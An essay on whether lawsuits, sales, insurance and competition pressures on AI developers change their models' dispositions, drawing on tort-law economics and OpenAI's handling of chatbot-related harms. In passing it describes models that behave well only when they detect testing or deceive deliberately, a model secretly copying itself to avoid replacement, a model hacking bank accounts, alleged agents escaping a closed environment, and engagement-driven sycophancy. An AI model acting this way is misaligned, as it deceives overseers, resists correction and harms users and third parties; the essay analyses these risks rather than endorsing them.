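# Whether incentives on AI developers can shape the dispositions of their models

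## The steps between a company's money and a model's behaviour

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answer to customers, investors, courts and regulators. Many people hope that these pressures will make AI safer, on the reasoning that a developer will take more care if harm costs it money. A model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data, so a fine or a lost lawsuit doesn't change it until someone retrains it. The question is whether making a company pay when its chatbot harms someone gives the next chatbot a different character or only fewer visible faults.

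Events alone rarely show whether pressure on a company changed its model's dispositions. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and died by suicide, sued the company in California. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI then announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use the chatbot, and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported in October that the company had also retrained the model to respond differently to people in crisis. Of these measures, only the retraining was an attempt to change the model's own tendencies. The order of events does not prove that the lawsuit caused the parental controls or the retraining, and OpenAI did not mention the suit when it announced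 the retraining.

### Five steps

Money has to act through five steps before it alters what a chatbot does:

1. An incentive reaches the company, for instance a claim for damages or a loss of customers.
2. Managers change a decision, such as when to release a model or how much to spend on testing it.
3. Engineers change the training.
4. The model's disposition changes. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, including in situations nobody has tested.
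5. The model's behaviour in use produces results that the company sees, such as complaints, usage figures or news reports.

The results the company sees at the end become a new incentive, so the path is a loop. Any step can succeed while the next one fails. For example, a lawsuit can frighten managers, who then spend the money on lawyers. Engineers can change the training and get a model that does better only on the questions they tested. Economists study how liability affects company decisions, and machine-learning researchers study how training affects models, so the case for the whole path depends on combining their results.

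### Behaviour and disposition

The simplest proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. On this account, a glass can be fragile even if no one ever drops it, and a chatbot that would encourage a paranoid user's delusions has that disposition even if no paranoid user has opened it yet.

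AI researchers usually call such a tendency a propensity and contrast it with a capability, which is what a model can do if it tries. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to build a bioweapon but refrains. Researchers can measure some propensities from choices. In one question from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that keeps taking the sure $10 gives up $5 on average to avoid risk. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in such propensities led to predictable differences in task performance.

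Inferring a disposition from behaviour is harder when the model has reasons, or something that works like reasons, to behave well under test. Suppose a chatbot responds well in all of a thousand test conversations with a suicidal user. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several things that could produce the same good answer, including a stable grasp of the value at stake, a shortcut that happened to score well in training, a habit triggered by signs of being in a test, and deliberate deception. Models that differed in this way would produce the same test results but could behave quite differently outside the test.

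Looking inside the model would help, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that practically all useful safety assessments still measure behaviour, because researchers do not understand the internals well enough. They also doubt that a model's answers about a situation predict what it does when it is in that situation. A tester might ask a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A model at work in a company's computer system would have to notice the news of its replacement among unrelated messages, and it could act on the news without being asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether a model's answers predict its behaviour is an open empirical question.

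### How engineers change a model

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge but no settled manner. Post-training then gives the model its manner, habits and limits, and is when a company mostly decides how its chatbot will treat people.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then have it respond to prompts and score each response on several measures, called reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. The training process adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of response that score highly and fewer of those that score poorly.

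The relative weight of the signals matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose engineers score answers only for accuracy and for how much users like them. A blunt answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking; a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.69. If accuracy counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.66. An engineer who changes the weight, perhaps because users seemed to prefer the result, can alter the model's character over a great many prompts without anyone telling the model to flatter.

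Before release, OpenAI runs a candidate model through evaluations, which are standard sets of test prompts with scored answers, and has experienced staff talk to it at length. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. As of May 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm. Tests for deception and made-up facts were used mainly to track progress. After it had to withdraw an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI promised to let such problems block a launch too.

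A/B tests leave few steps between commercial incentives and the model. They can show what users like within days, but they are poorly suited to detecting harm that takes months to appear or that falls on someone other than the user.

### The incentives

Sales are the most constant pressure on a developer, and they can reward bad behaviour in its models. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has ruled on those allegations, but the mechanism is plausible, because a chatbot that people enjoy can earn more than one that corrects them. Investors may add to this pressure when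 they reward growth. Reputation can push a developer in either direction, depending on whether the public hears about a model's appeal or the harm it does.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways the law influences developers. Regulators can require safety practices in advance, the state can punish a company that ignores them, and courts can make a company pay damages after harm has happened. How strongly damages influence a developer depends on the liability rule. A company pays under negligence only if it took less than reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

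In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Under negligence, the account holders must show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, so a developer that had tested thoroughly might owe nothing. Under strict liability, the testing would be no defence. Negligence therefore gives a company a reason to meet whatever standard courts apply, while strict liability gives it a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet require.

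American courts have not settled whether strict liability or negligence covers chatbots, and the Raines pleaded both in their *First Amended Complaint*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. The European Union is moving faster. From December 2026, a directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still finding out in San Francisco, at the start of that month, whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

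Insurers could in principle charge developers more for cover if their models are riskier. In 2026, however, more insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A developer without cover bears its own losses, which gives it some incentive to reduce risk, but no insurer is checking its models and setting a premium based on what it finds.

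### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

A company can respond to any of these incentives without retraining its model. It can put a filter between the model and the user, check users' ages, or rewrite its terms of use. OpenAI has done a good deal of this alongside its training. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added a version of the chatbot with quiet hours, break reminders, and its own rules for the model, such as a ban on romantic language.

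Philosophers call this sort of protection a "masker". Bubble wrap, for example, keeps a glass from breaking when it is knocked but leaves it fragile. Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, reply that a wrapped glass no longer has the disposition to break when struck, only the disposition to break when struck without its wrapping. For AI, this disagreement matters less than how the model behaves without the filter. A user may find a way round the filter, or the company may put the same model into another product that lacks it. A model's clean record also isn't enough to tell whether a disposition is being masked. As *On Dispositional Masks* points out, bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass.

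Safeguards around a model can still be a better remedy than changing the model. An alert to a parent may help a teenager in danger more than any improvement in the chatbot's tone. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families claimed that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities about the shooter's account after it was flagged for planning gun violence, and that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge her (Michigan Public, 2026). Retraining might have dealt with the second complaint, but the first concerns a decision by people at the company.

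Terms of use are the response that does the least to change the model, since they change only who is to blame. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI argued in the Raine case that Adam had broken its terms and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that the model had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If a company wins with an argument like OpenAI's, it has less to fear from the next lawsuit and the model stays the same.

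OpenAI's work on users in crisis in October 2025 combined training with safeguards outside the model, which makes their effects hard to separate. The company estimated that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%, but it had introduced extra safeguards and the improved model together. It had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which protects users without changing the original models. Evaluations of the model itself are better evidence of a change from training. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found the new version 91% compliant with OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers on the same subject. The model's behaviour therefore changed in a kind of conversation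 that the company had studied, defined and trained for, but these evaluations do not measure whether its disposition changed in conversations that nobody had anticipated.

### Where the path may break

OpenAI knew about its models' failures in handling suicide and self-harm, could partly measure them and could afford to work on them. Financial incentives seem to have the least effect on a model's behaviour where one of those conditions is missing.

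Sometimes nobody notices that an AI system has contributed to harm. If a thief uses one to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, so she won't know to sue the developer, and the developer won't know there is something to fix. Companies can also be slow to notice what their own systems do. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations allege in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed environment in July 2026 and hacked into an outside platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later.

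Other failures are hard to learn from because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. OpenAI has also noted that signs of danger can be spread across many messages, which makes them even harder to detect. With a very large number of users, one message in 10,000 still provides a steady supply of examples, but a failure that happens once in ten years gives engineers almost nothing to train on and managers no trend to worry about.

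Some harms would cost more than the company could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss beyond its means, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people could bankrupt the developer, and a larger death toll would not then increase the amount it paid.

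## What economic models predict a company will spend on safety

Economists who study accident law have focused mostly on how the threat of damages affects a manager's decision about what to spend on safety. Their models can be worked through with arithmetic and give exact conditions under which a company will buy a precaution.

### The basic model

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard version. A company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the last. An accident causes a loss L. The expected cost to society is then

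x + p(x)L

and the best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. At x* the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar (in symbols, −p′(x*)L = 1). Below that level the company is passing up precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost, and above it the precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

A company under strict liability pays for its own care and for the whole loss, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)L. It therefore chooses x* without anyone having to tell it what x* is. This assumes that the company cares only about its expected cost, that damages equal the harm, and that the company always pays them.

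Suppose an AI developer can spend $30 million a year on a precaution, such as extra testing and retraining, that reduces its model's annual chance of causing a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The expected annual loss falls from $100 million to $50 million. A developer that pays for all the harm therefore buys the precaution, because it saves an expected $50 million by spending $30 million.

The developer would no longer buy the precaution if it had only $2 billion to lose, because it would be spending $30 million to cut its expected payment from $20 million to $10 million. It also wouldn't buy the precaution if it had plenty of money but courts would make it pay in only 30% of cases, because it would then save only $15 million. Either way, the precaution would still prevent $50 million of expected harm.

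Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at x*, which here means buying the precaution, a developer that complies spends $30 million and owes no damages, while one that doesn't comply expects to pay $100 million in damages. So the developer buys the precaution under this rule too, provided it could pay the damages and would be made to.

The two rules give the developer different incentives to release the model at all. Even with the precaution, $50 million of expected harm remains. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that harm as well as the precaution, so the model is worth releasing only if it brings in more than $80 million a year. Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining harm, so the developer would release a model that brings in $60 million even though it costs society $80 million.

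Courts also need more information under negligence, because they have to determine both x* and what the company did, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm. If a court can't observe some kind of care, it can't include it in the standard, and the company then has no legal reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and his encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) adds research and development. This gap could be large for AI developers, because a court can check whether a company ran a particular test before release but would struggle to say how much research into a model's dispositions was enough. However, a company that doesn't know how much care the court will require may spend more than x* to avoid being found negligent.

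Customers can sometimes give companies the incentive that courts otherwise would. If buyers could see how risky each company's product was, they would pay less for the riskier ones, and in Shavell's model companies would then choose x* without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for its product, so without liability it spends nothing. Most chatbot users are probably closer to the second case. Customers' choices also do little to protect people who don't buy the product, such as the owners of the hacked bank accounts in van der Merwe and colleagues' example.

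### Losses larger than the company

The $2 billion developer is judgment-proof for most of the loss it might cause, meaning it could not pay for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), a company whose assets y are smaller than the loss L chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

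Shavell also found that a negligence rule can deter better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the developer's chance of having to pay, which saves 0.5% of the developer's assets. That exceeds the precaution's $30 million cost only if the developer has more than $6 billion. Under negligence, the precaution removes the liability and saves 1%, so a developer with more than $3 billion will buy it. The table shows what the precaution saves in each case, assuming that courts apply the negligence standard without error.

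| Developer's position | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Buys for $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Yes, under both |
| Has $4 billion to lose | $20 million | $40 million | Only under negligence |
| Has $2 billion to lose | $10 million | $20 million | No, under neither |
| Can pay in full, but has to in only 30% of cases | $15 million | $30 million | No under strict liability; breaks even under negligence |

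The advantage of negligence depends on how well courts can judge a developer's care. If judges can't tell whether $30 million of extra training was worth the money, or whether the developer did it properly, there is no longer a sharp line between owing full damages and owing nothing.

Having too few assets to cover the harm it might cause can also lead a company to release a product it otherwise wouldn't. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its expected penalty is small. Under strict liability, the developer with $2 billion skips the precaution and expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, so it would release a model that brings in $25 million a year even though the model causes $100 million of expected harm.

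Insurance may not solve this, because companies whose assets are smaller than the possible loss have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for liability that he would never have had to pay himself. Shavell shows that such a company will buy no cover if it cares only about average costs. If it dislikes risk, it will buy cover only if its assets are above a certain level.

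The law could require the developer to insure, but the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. Suppose the $2 billion developer must carry $10 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can observe the precaution, the premium is $100 million without it and $50 million with it. The developer buys the precaution to save $50 million on the premium, just as a fully liable company would buy it to reduce its expected losses. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any accident, so the developer gains nothing from being careful. In Shavell's model it then takes no care, which is usually worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that paying the premium leaves the company with less to lose,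 which further weakens its motive to take care.

Shavell expected that insurers could cheaply verify that a plant had installed a safety device but might be unable to tell how well it trained its operators. An insurer of AI developers would probably face the same difficulty, because it could more easily confirm that a chatbot has a filter or an age check than that retraining had changed the model's dispositions. Compulsory insurance might therefore give developers more reason to add safeguards around the model than to change the model itself.

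Other remedies also have drawbacks. The state could bar companies with few assets from risky work, but this would also keep out some whose products are worth more than the harm they are likely to do. It could make parent companies or lenders liable too, which helps if they have money and some control over the company. Or it could tax the expected harm each year instead of waiting for an accident. The $2 billion developer can't pay $10 billion, but it can pay a tax of $100 million, and it will take the precaution if doing so cuts the tax to $50 million. But the tax office would have to know the probabilities, whereas a court applying strict liability can wait and measure the damage.

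### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

Some victims don't sue because they never learn that an AI system was involved, or because they lose too little to justify a lawsuit. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim loses $100 and would have to spend $200 to sue. The injurer could spend $1 on precautions to cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%, but has no reason to because the victim won't sue. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to a great many people could do a lot of damage without any of them suing its developer.

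Proving cause is another obstacle. Courts have traditionally made a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a chatbot contributed to some users' breakdowns, but the chance that it caused any given one was only 40%, its developer would never pay and would have no legal reason to reduce the risk. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which the developer would pay 40% of the loss each time. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive if the court estimates the percentage accurately.

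The general remedy is to charge the company more when it is caught. If a company pays for harm with probability q, courts can set damages at L/q, so that its expected payment per accident is q × L/q = L. For the developer that pays in 30% of cases, damages would be $10 billion divided by 0.3, or about $33.3 billion, and the precaution would again save it $50 million.

Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, while one that causes an obvious accident should not, however badly it behaved. They also doubt that punitive damages do much to punish a corporation, because the money often comes from shareholders and customers rather than the employees at fault.

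The multiplier doesn't help much when the company is also short of money. A developer with exactly $10 billion can pay ordinary damages in full, but it can't pay $33.3 billion. It still loses at most $10 billion, in 30% of cases, so the precaution saves it only $15 million and it doesn't buy the precaution. Under strict liability, it would need more than $20 billion in assets before the higher damages led it to buy. The formula also fails for harm that is never discovered, because if q is zero no court ever awards the damages.

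American law may not allow awards that large. In Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker, the US Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensation. The 30% example requires about $2.30 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation. Under a one-to-one limit, the developer would owe $20 billion, and the precaution would save it exactly the $30 million it costs. In *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, Hersch and Viscusi criticise the Court for basing its limit on the median ratio in past verdicts, which they say is scientifically unsound. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, says the Court has all but rejected deterrence as a reason for such awards in favour of retribution, though states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence under their own law. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make AI developers pay in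 advance for catastrophes they could not afford afterwards.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that bear on whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or through safety rules:

- how much companies know about the risk compared with a regulator
- whether companies could pay in full for the harm
- whether they might escape being sued
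- what each system costs to run

Liability works better when the company can weigh costs and risks that a regulator would have to guess at. It is also often cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to keep working in years when nothing goes wrong. The case for regulation is stronger if companies can't pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued, because a safety rule applies before the accident and doesn't depend on anyone suing. Shavell thought existing practice broadly fitted this analysis, with courts mostly handling ordinary accidents and the state regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

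For AI, some factors favor liability and others weigh against it. Developers know much more than regulators do about how they trained their models, and liability is a cheap way to handle a $10 billion accident that happens once in a century, because it costs nothing until then. But hardly any company could pay for the largest losses, and less visible losses may never reach a court. On this analysis, liability is better suited to harm like that alleged in the Raine case, where there is a known victim and a solvent company, than to a catastrophe. Under safety rules, a company that complies doesn't pay for the harm that remains and may still release too much. Shavell's 1986 paper suggests that a combination of remedies would probably work best, since each is imperfect.

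### What gets measured

The models so far treat care as a single quantity, but a safety team does many things, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which supporters expected would make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

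The teacher has limited time and attention, so more effort on one task usually makes effort on the other more costly. Suppose an employer can measure task 1 perfectly and can't measure task 2 at all, and that the employee will do some of task 2 without being paid extra for it. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the employee's costs of effort, and equals the amount of task 2 that an extra unit of task 1 displaces. Say an hour of either task is worth $100. If an extra hour on the measured task displaces half an hour of the other, the best bonus is $50 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is nothing. If the tasks help each other, so that an extra hour on one adds half an hour to the other, the best bonus is $150.

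In an extreme case, even a small bonus ruins the work. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether her builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a job done without care is worthless to her. The builder doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so on a fixed fee he will divide them as she asks. If she offers any bonus for speed, he will spend them all on speed. Bonuses for low injury rates can go wrong in a similar way if they draw managers' attention away from rarer dangers.

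A developer under legal and public pressure is in a position similar to the teacher's. Courts and newspapers respond to failures they can see, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and engineers can build tests for those. Nobody can easily reward the company for removing a tendency that has never caused a visible failure. If the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers, more pressure over visible failures could make hidden tendencies worse. If they help each other, for example because training a model to be honest with distressed users also makes it more honest elsewhere, that pressure would reduce hidden tendencies too. The sign of C₁₂ therefore determines whether liability for ordinary harms also protects people against unusual ones. That sign depends on how training works, which economic theory can't settle.

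Holmstrom and Milgrom's own remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, who earns something closer to a fixed wage. A developer could do this by keeping a separate group to look for unfamiliar failures and not judging it by test scores. The company would still face the same incentives from courts and customers, so managers would have to protect that group's budget when money was short.

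### Competition between developers

Competition makes precautions more expensive. If extra testing delays a release and customers go to a rival, the developer in the running example loses those sales on top of the $30 million. Once the lost sales exceed $20 million, even a fully liable company will skip the precaution, although much of its loss would be the rival's gain and not a loss to society.

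*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The parameter e measures how bad each team considers another team's success, from 0 (not bad at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains se/µ per unit of safety given up from the better chance of winning, and loses 1/n from the added risk if it would have won anyway. The two balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two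 such teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how close its rival is. The risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more than cutting corners. These percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts, and the model leaves out courts and customers.

### Whether care lowers the risk

All of these accident models assume that taking more care makes an accident less likely. Shavell defines p(x) so that it falls whenever x rises. In the race model, a team that chooses s = 1 is completely safe. The assumption is reasonable for a tanker truck with a double wall, because engineers understand how a second wall prevents a leak. It is disputed for a trained model, because a developer that spends $30 million on retraining may get a model that does better on its tests but is just as likely as before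 to cause the $10 billion loss.

Recent work on AI also assumes that the developer knows how much accuracy its money buys. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that sometimes produces confident falsehoods. The developer can invest in accuracy, which the doctor can't observe, and the doctor can spend effort checking the output. The paper has useful results about who should pay for errors. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest. Making the doctor liable gives her the right incentive to check but leaves the developer with no reason to invest, so it is worthwhile only if her checking matters enough. A better system can make things worse if it leads doctors to stop checking while checking is still needed.

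Shavell's survey covers people who can't fully control what they do. A driver chooses how attentive to be in general but may still swerve because of a sneeze. Similarly, a developer chooses how to train a model but not each reply. In Shavell's account, though, more attention makes a driver safer on average, while more training may not make a model safer. His encyclopedia entry briefly considers the case in which care has no effect on the probability of an accident. Victims then still have a reason to sue, but the cost of their lawsuits is wasted because they prevent no accidents.

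*Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* drops the assumption that people know how effort turns into results. In its model they learn this only by trying, and a reward can reduce their effort if they discover they are less able than they believed. Data from a field experiment that offered payments to students, parents and teachers in 50 Houston public schools were consistent with that prediction. Similarly, a developer that retrains its model in response to the threat of lawsuits, and finds that the failures keep coming back, may find it commercially sensible to spend less on training and more on filters or lawyers.

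A developer trying to prevent a rare disaster would get even less feedback. With a 1% yearly chance of the $10 billion loss, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding the loss for ten years. The precaution raises that to about 95%. After ten years without the loss, its managers would still know almost nothing about whether the $30 million a year had bought any safety.

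## Statistical studies of whether liability made products safer

Injured customers in the United States once usually had to show that a manufacturer had been careless or had broken a promise about its product. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts began to let them win by showing that the product was defective. Lawsuits multiplied, and economists have since studied whether the companies that faced them made safer products. The studies cover aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices rather than AI, but they address the first step in the path from incentives to model dispositions, which is whether incentives change a company's decisions.

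Lawsuits do seem to cost a company's owners money. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), the economist Viscusi describes a study he did with Joni Hersch of share prices around 29 product liability cases. Prices fell significantly relative to those of similar companies after awards, and also fell when newspapers reported that a case was pending. It is much harder to show that managers then responded in ways that prevented injuries.

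### Early studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability probably adds little to the safety of many widely sold goods. They credit it only with safety that companies wouldn't have provided anyway to keep customers and satisfy regulators. Carmakers, for example, added electronic stability control partly because buyers wanted it. The case for liability is stronger for a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, because buyers and regulators may not realise how useful it is.

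Polinsky and Shavell looked for studies that compared the growth of litigation with accident rates. George Priest had found no effect on overall accident rates during the 1970s and 1980s, but defective products may cause so few accidents that a modest improvement would not have shown up. Other researchers had studied single industries: Andrew Craig and Robert Martin studied small private aircraft, John Graham studied cars, and Richard Manning studied the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

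| Product | Growth in liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate fell more slowly in 1970–1989 than in 1950–1969 |
| Cars | Litigation increased between 1950 and 1988 | Graham detected no effect on the death rate |
| Childhood vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

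Graham also studied five car safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that liability had sometimes sped up an improvement but had never been necessary for one, and that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to the risk of a bad reputation.

These studies would probably have picked up a large effect, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. Regulation, technology and people's habits were changing at the same time as the law. The slower fall in aircraft accidents may only mean that manufacturers had already made the easiest improvements. More accidents also lead to more lawsuits, which can hide any reduction in accidents that lawsuits cause.

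### Lost sales

Polinsky and Shavell think customers often do more than courts to make companies careful. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%. The juice company Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after E. coli in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 three years later, after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

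Safety can also attract customers. Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars because of their reputation for safety, and Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting its planes with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground.

Losses this large would worry any manager, but they didn't always result from something the company had done wrong. Criminal tampering caused the Tylenol deaths. A US study later attributed the sudden acceleration to driver error, so Audi may have lost most of its American sales over a fault its cars didn't have. Polinsky and Shavell also chose cases in which sales had changed sharply and left out dangerous products that kept selling well, so their examples can't show how often customers punish companies for real defects.

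They expect customers to respond weakly to harms that are small or infrequent, appear many years later, are hard to trace to the product, or are concealed, because people are less likely to notice them. A company that causes such harms might lose few sales or none.

Polinsky and Shavell also find the case for liability stronger when the victims are not the company's customers, such as fishermen when an oil spill pollutes their fishing waters. Most victims of an AI catastrophe could likewise be non-customers.

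### What the early studies compared

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that none of this evidence shows how safe products would be if nobody could sue. The studies of cars, aircraft and vaccines all concern the move from negligence to liability for defects. Customers could already sue careless manufacturers before that move, so the studies measure at most the effect of adding a stricter rule.

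They also doubt that the results apply to ordinary goods. The technology that keeps a plane in the air also prevents its worst accidents, so manufacturers would work hard on it even without lawsuits, and biology and regulation limit how far a company can redesign a vaccine. Graham also had to use rough measures. He estimated liability from the number of reported court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash, and he counted deaths but not injuries.

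Goldberg and Zipursky point to a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large firms. The executives said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what to change. Goldberg and Zipursky add that lawsuits can uncover dangers that journalists and regulators then take up. If so, some of the improvement in safety that Polinsky and Shavell credit to customers and regulators began with lawsuits.

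In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They note that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which liability reduced product accidents. Manufacturers can make planes harder to stall or give them backup landing gear, and can make vaccines from inactivated viruses, so liability could have had a real effect on the safety of these products. Two surveys of executives, in 1986 and 1987, produced markedly different results.

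The researchers answer the point about negligence by arguing that companies already taking precautions to avoid negligence claims should have taken more once they could also lose lawsuits over defects. Accident rates should then have fallen, but the researchers found no decline.

Finding no change in accident rates after a switch from negligence to strict liability does not show that liability has no effect on safety. In Shavell's own model, companies take the same care under both rules if courts judge that care accurately, so the switch would leave accident rates unchanged even if companies were careful only because they feared lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell can reply that courts miss some precautions and that the number of lawsuits also rose, so the change should still have made companies more careful. Even so, the early studies show at most that extra liability made no large difference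 in a few closely regulated industries.

### Aircraft whose makers could no longer be sued

A better test compares products whose makers' liability changed with similar products whose makers' liability stayed the same. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 made this comparison possible for small aircraft, because it barred most claims against a manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old when the law took effect, and younger planes reached the limit at different times afterward.

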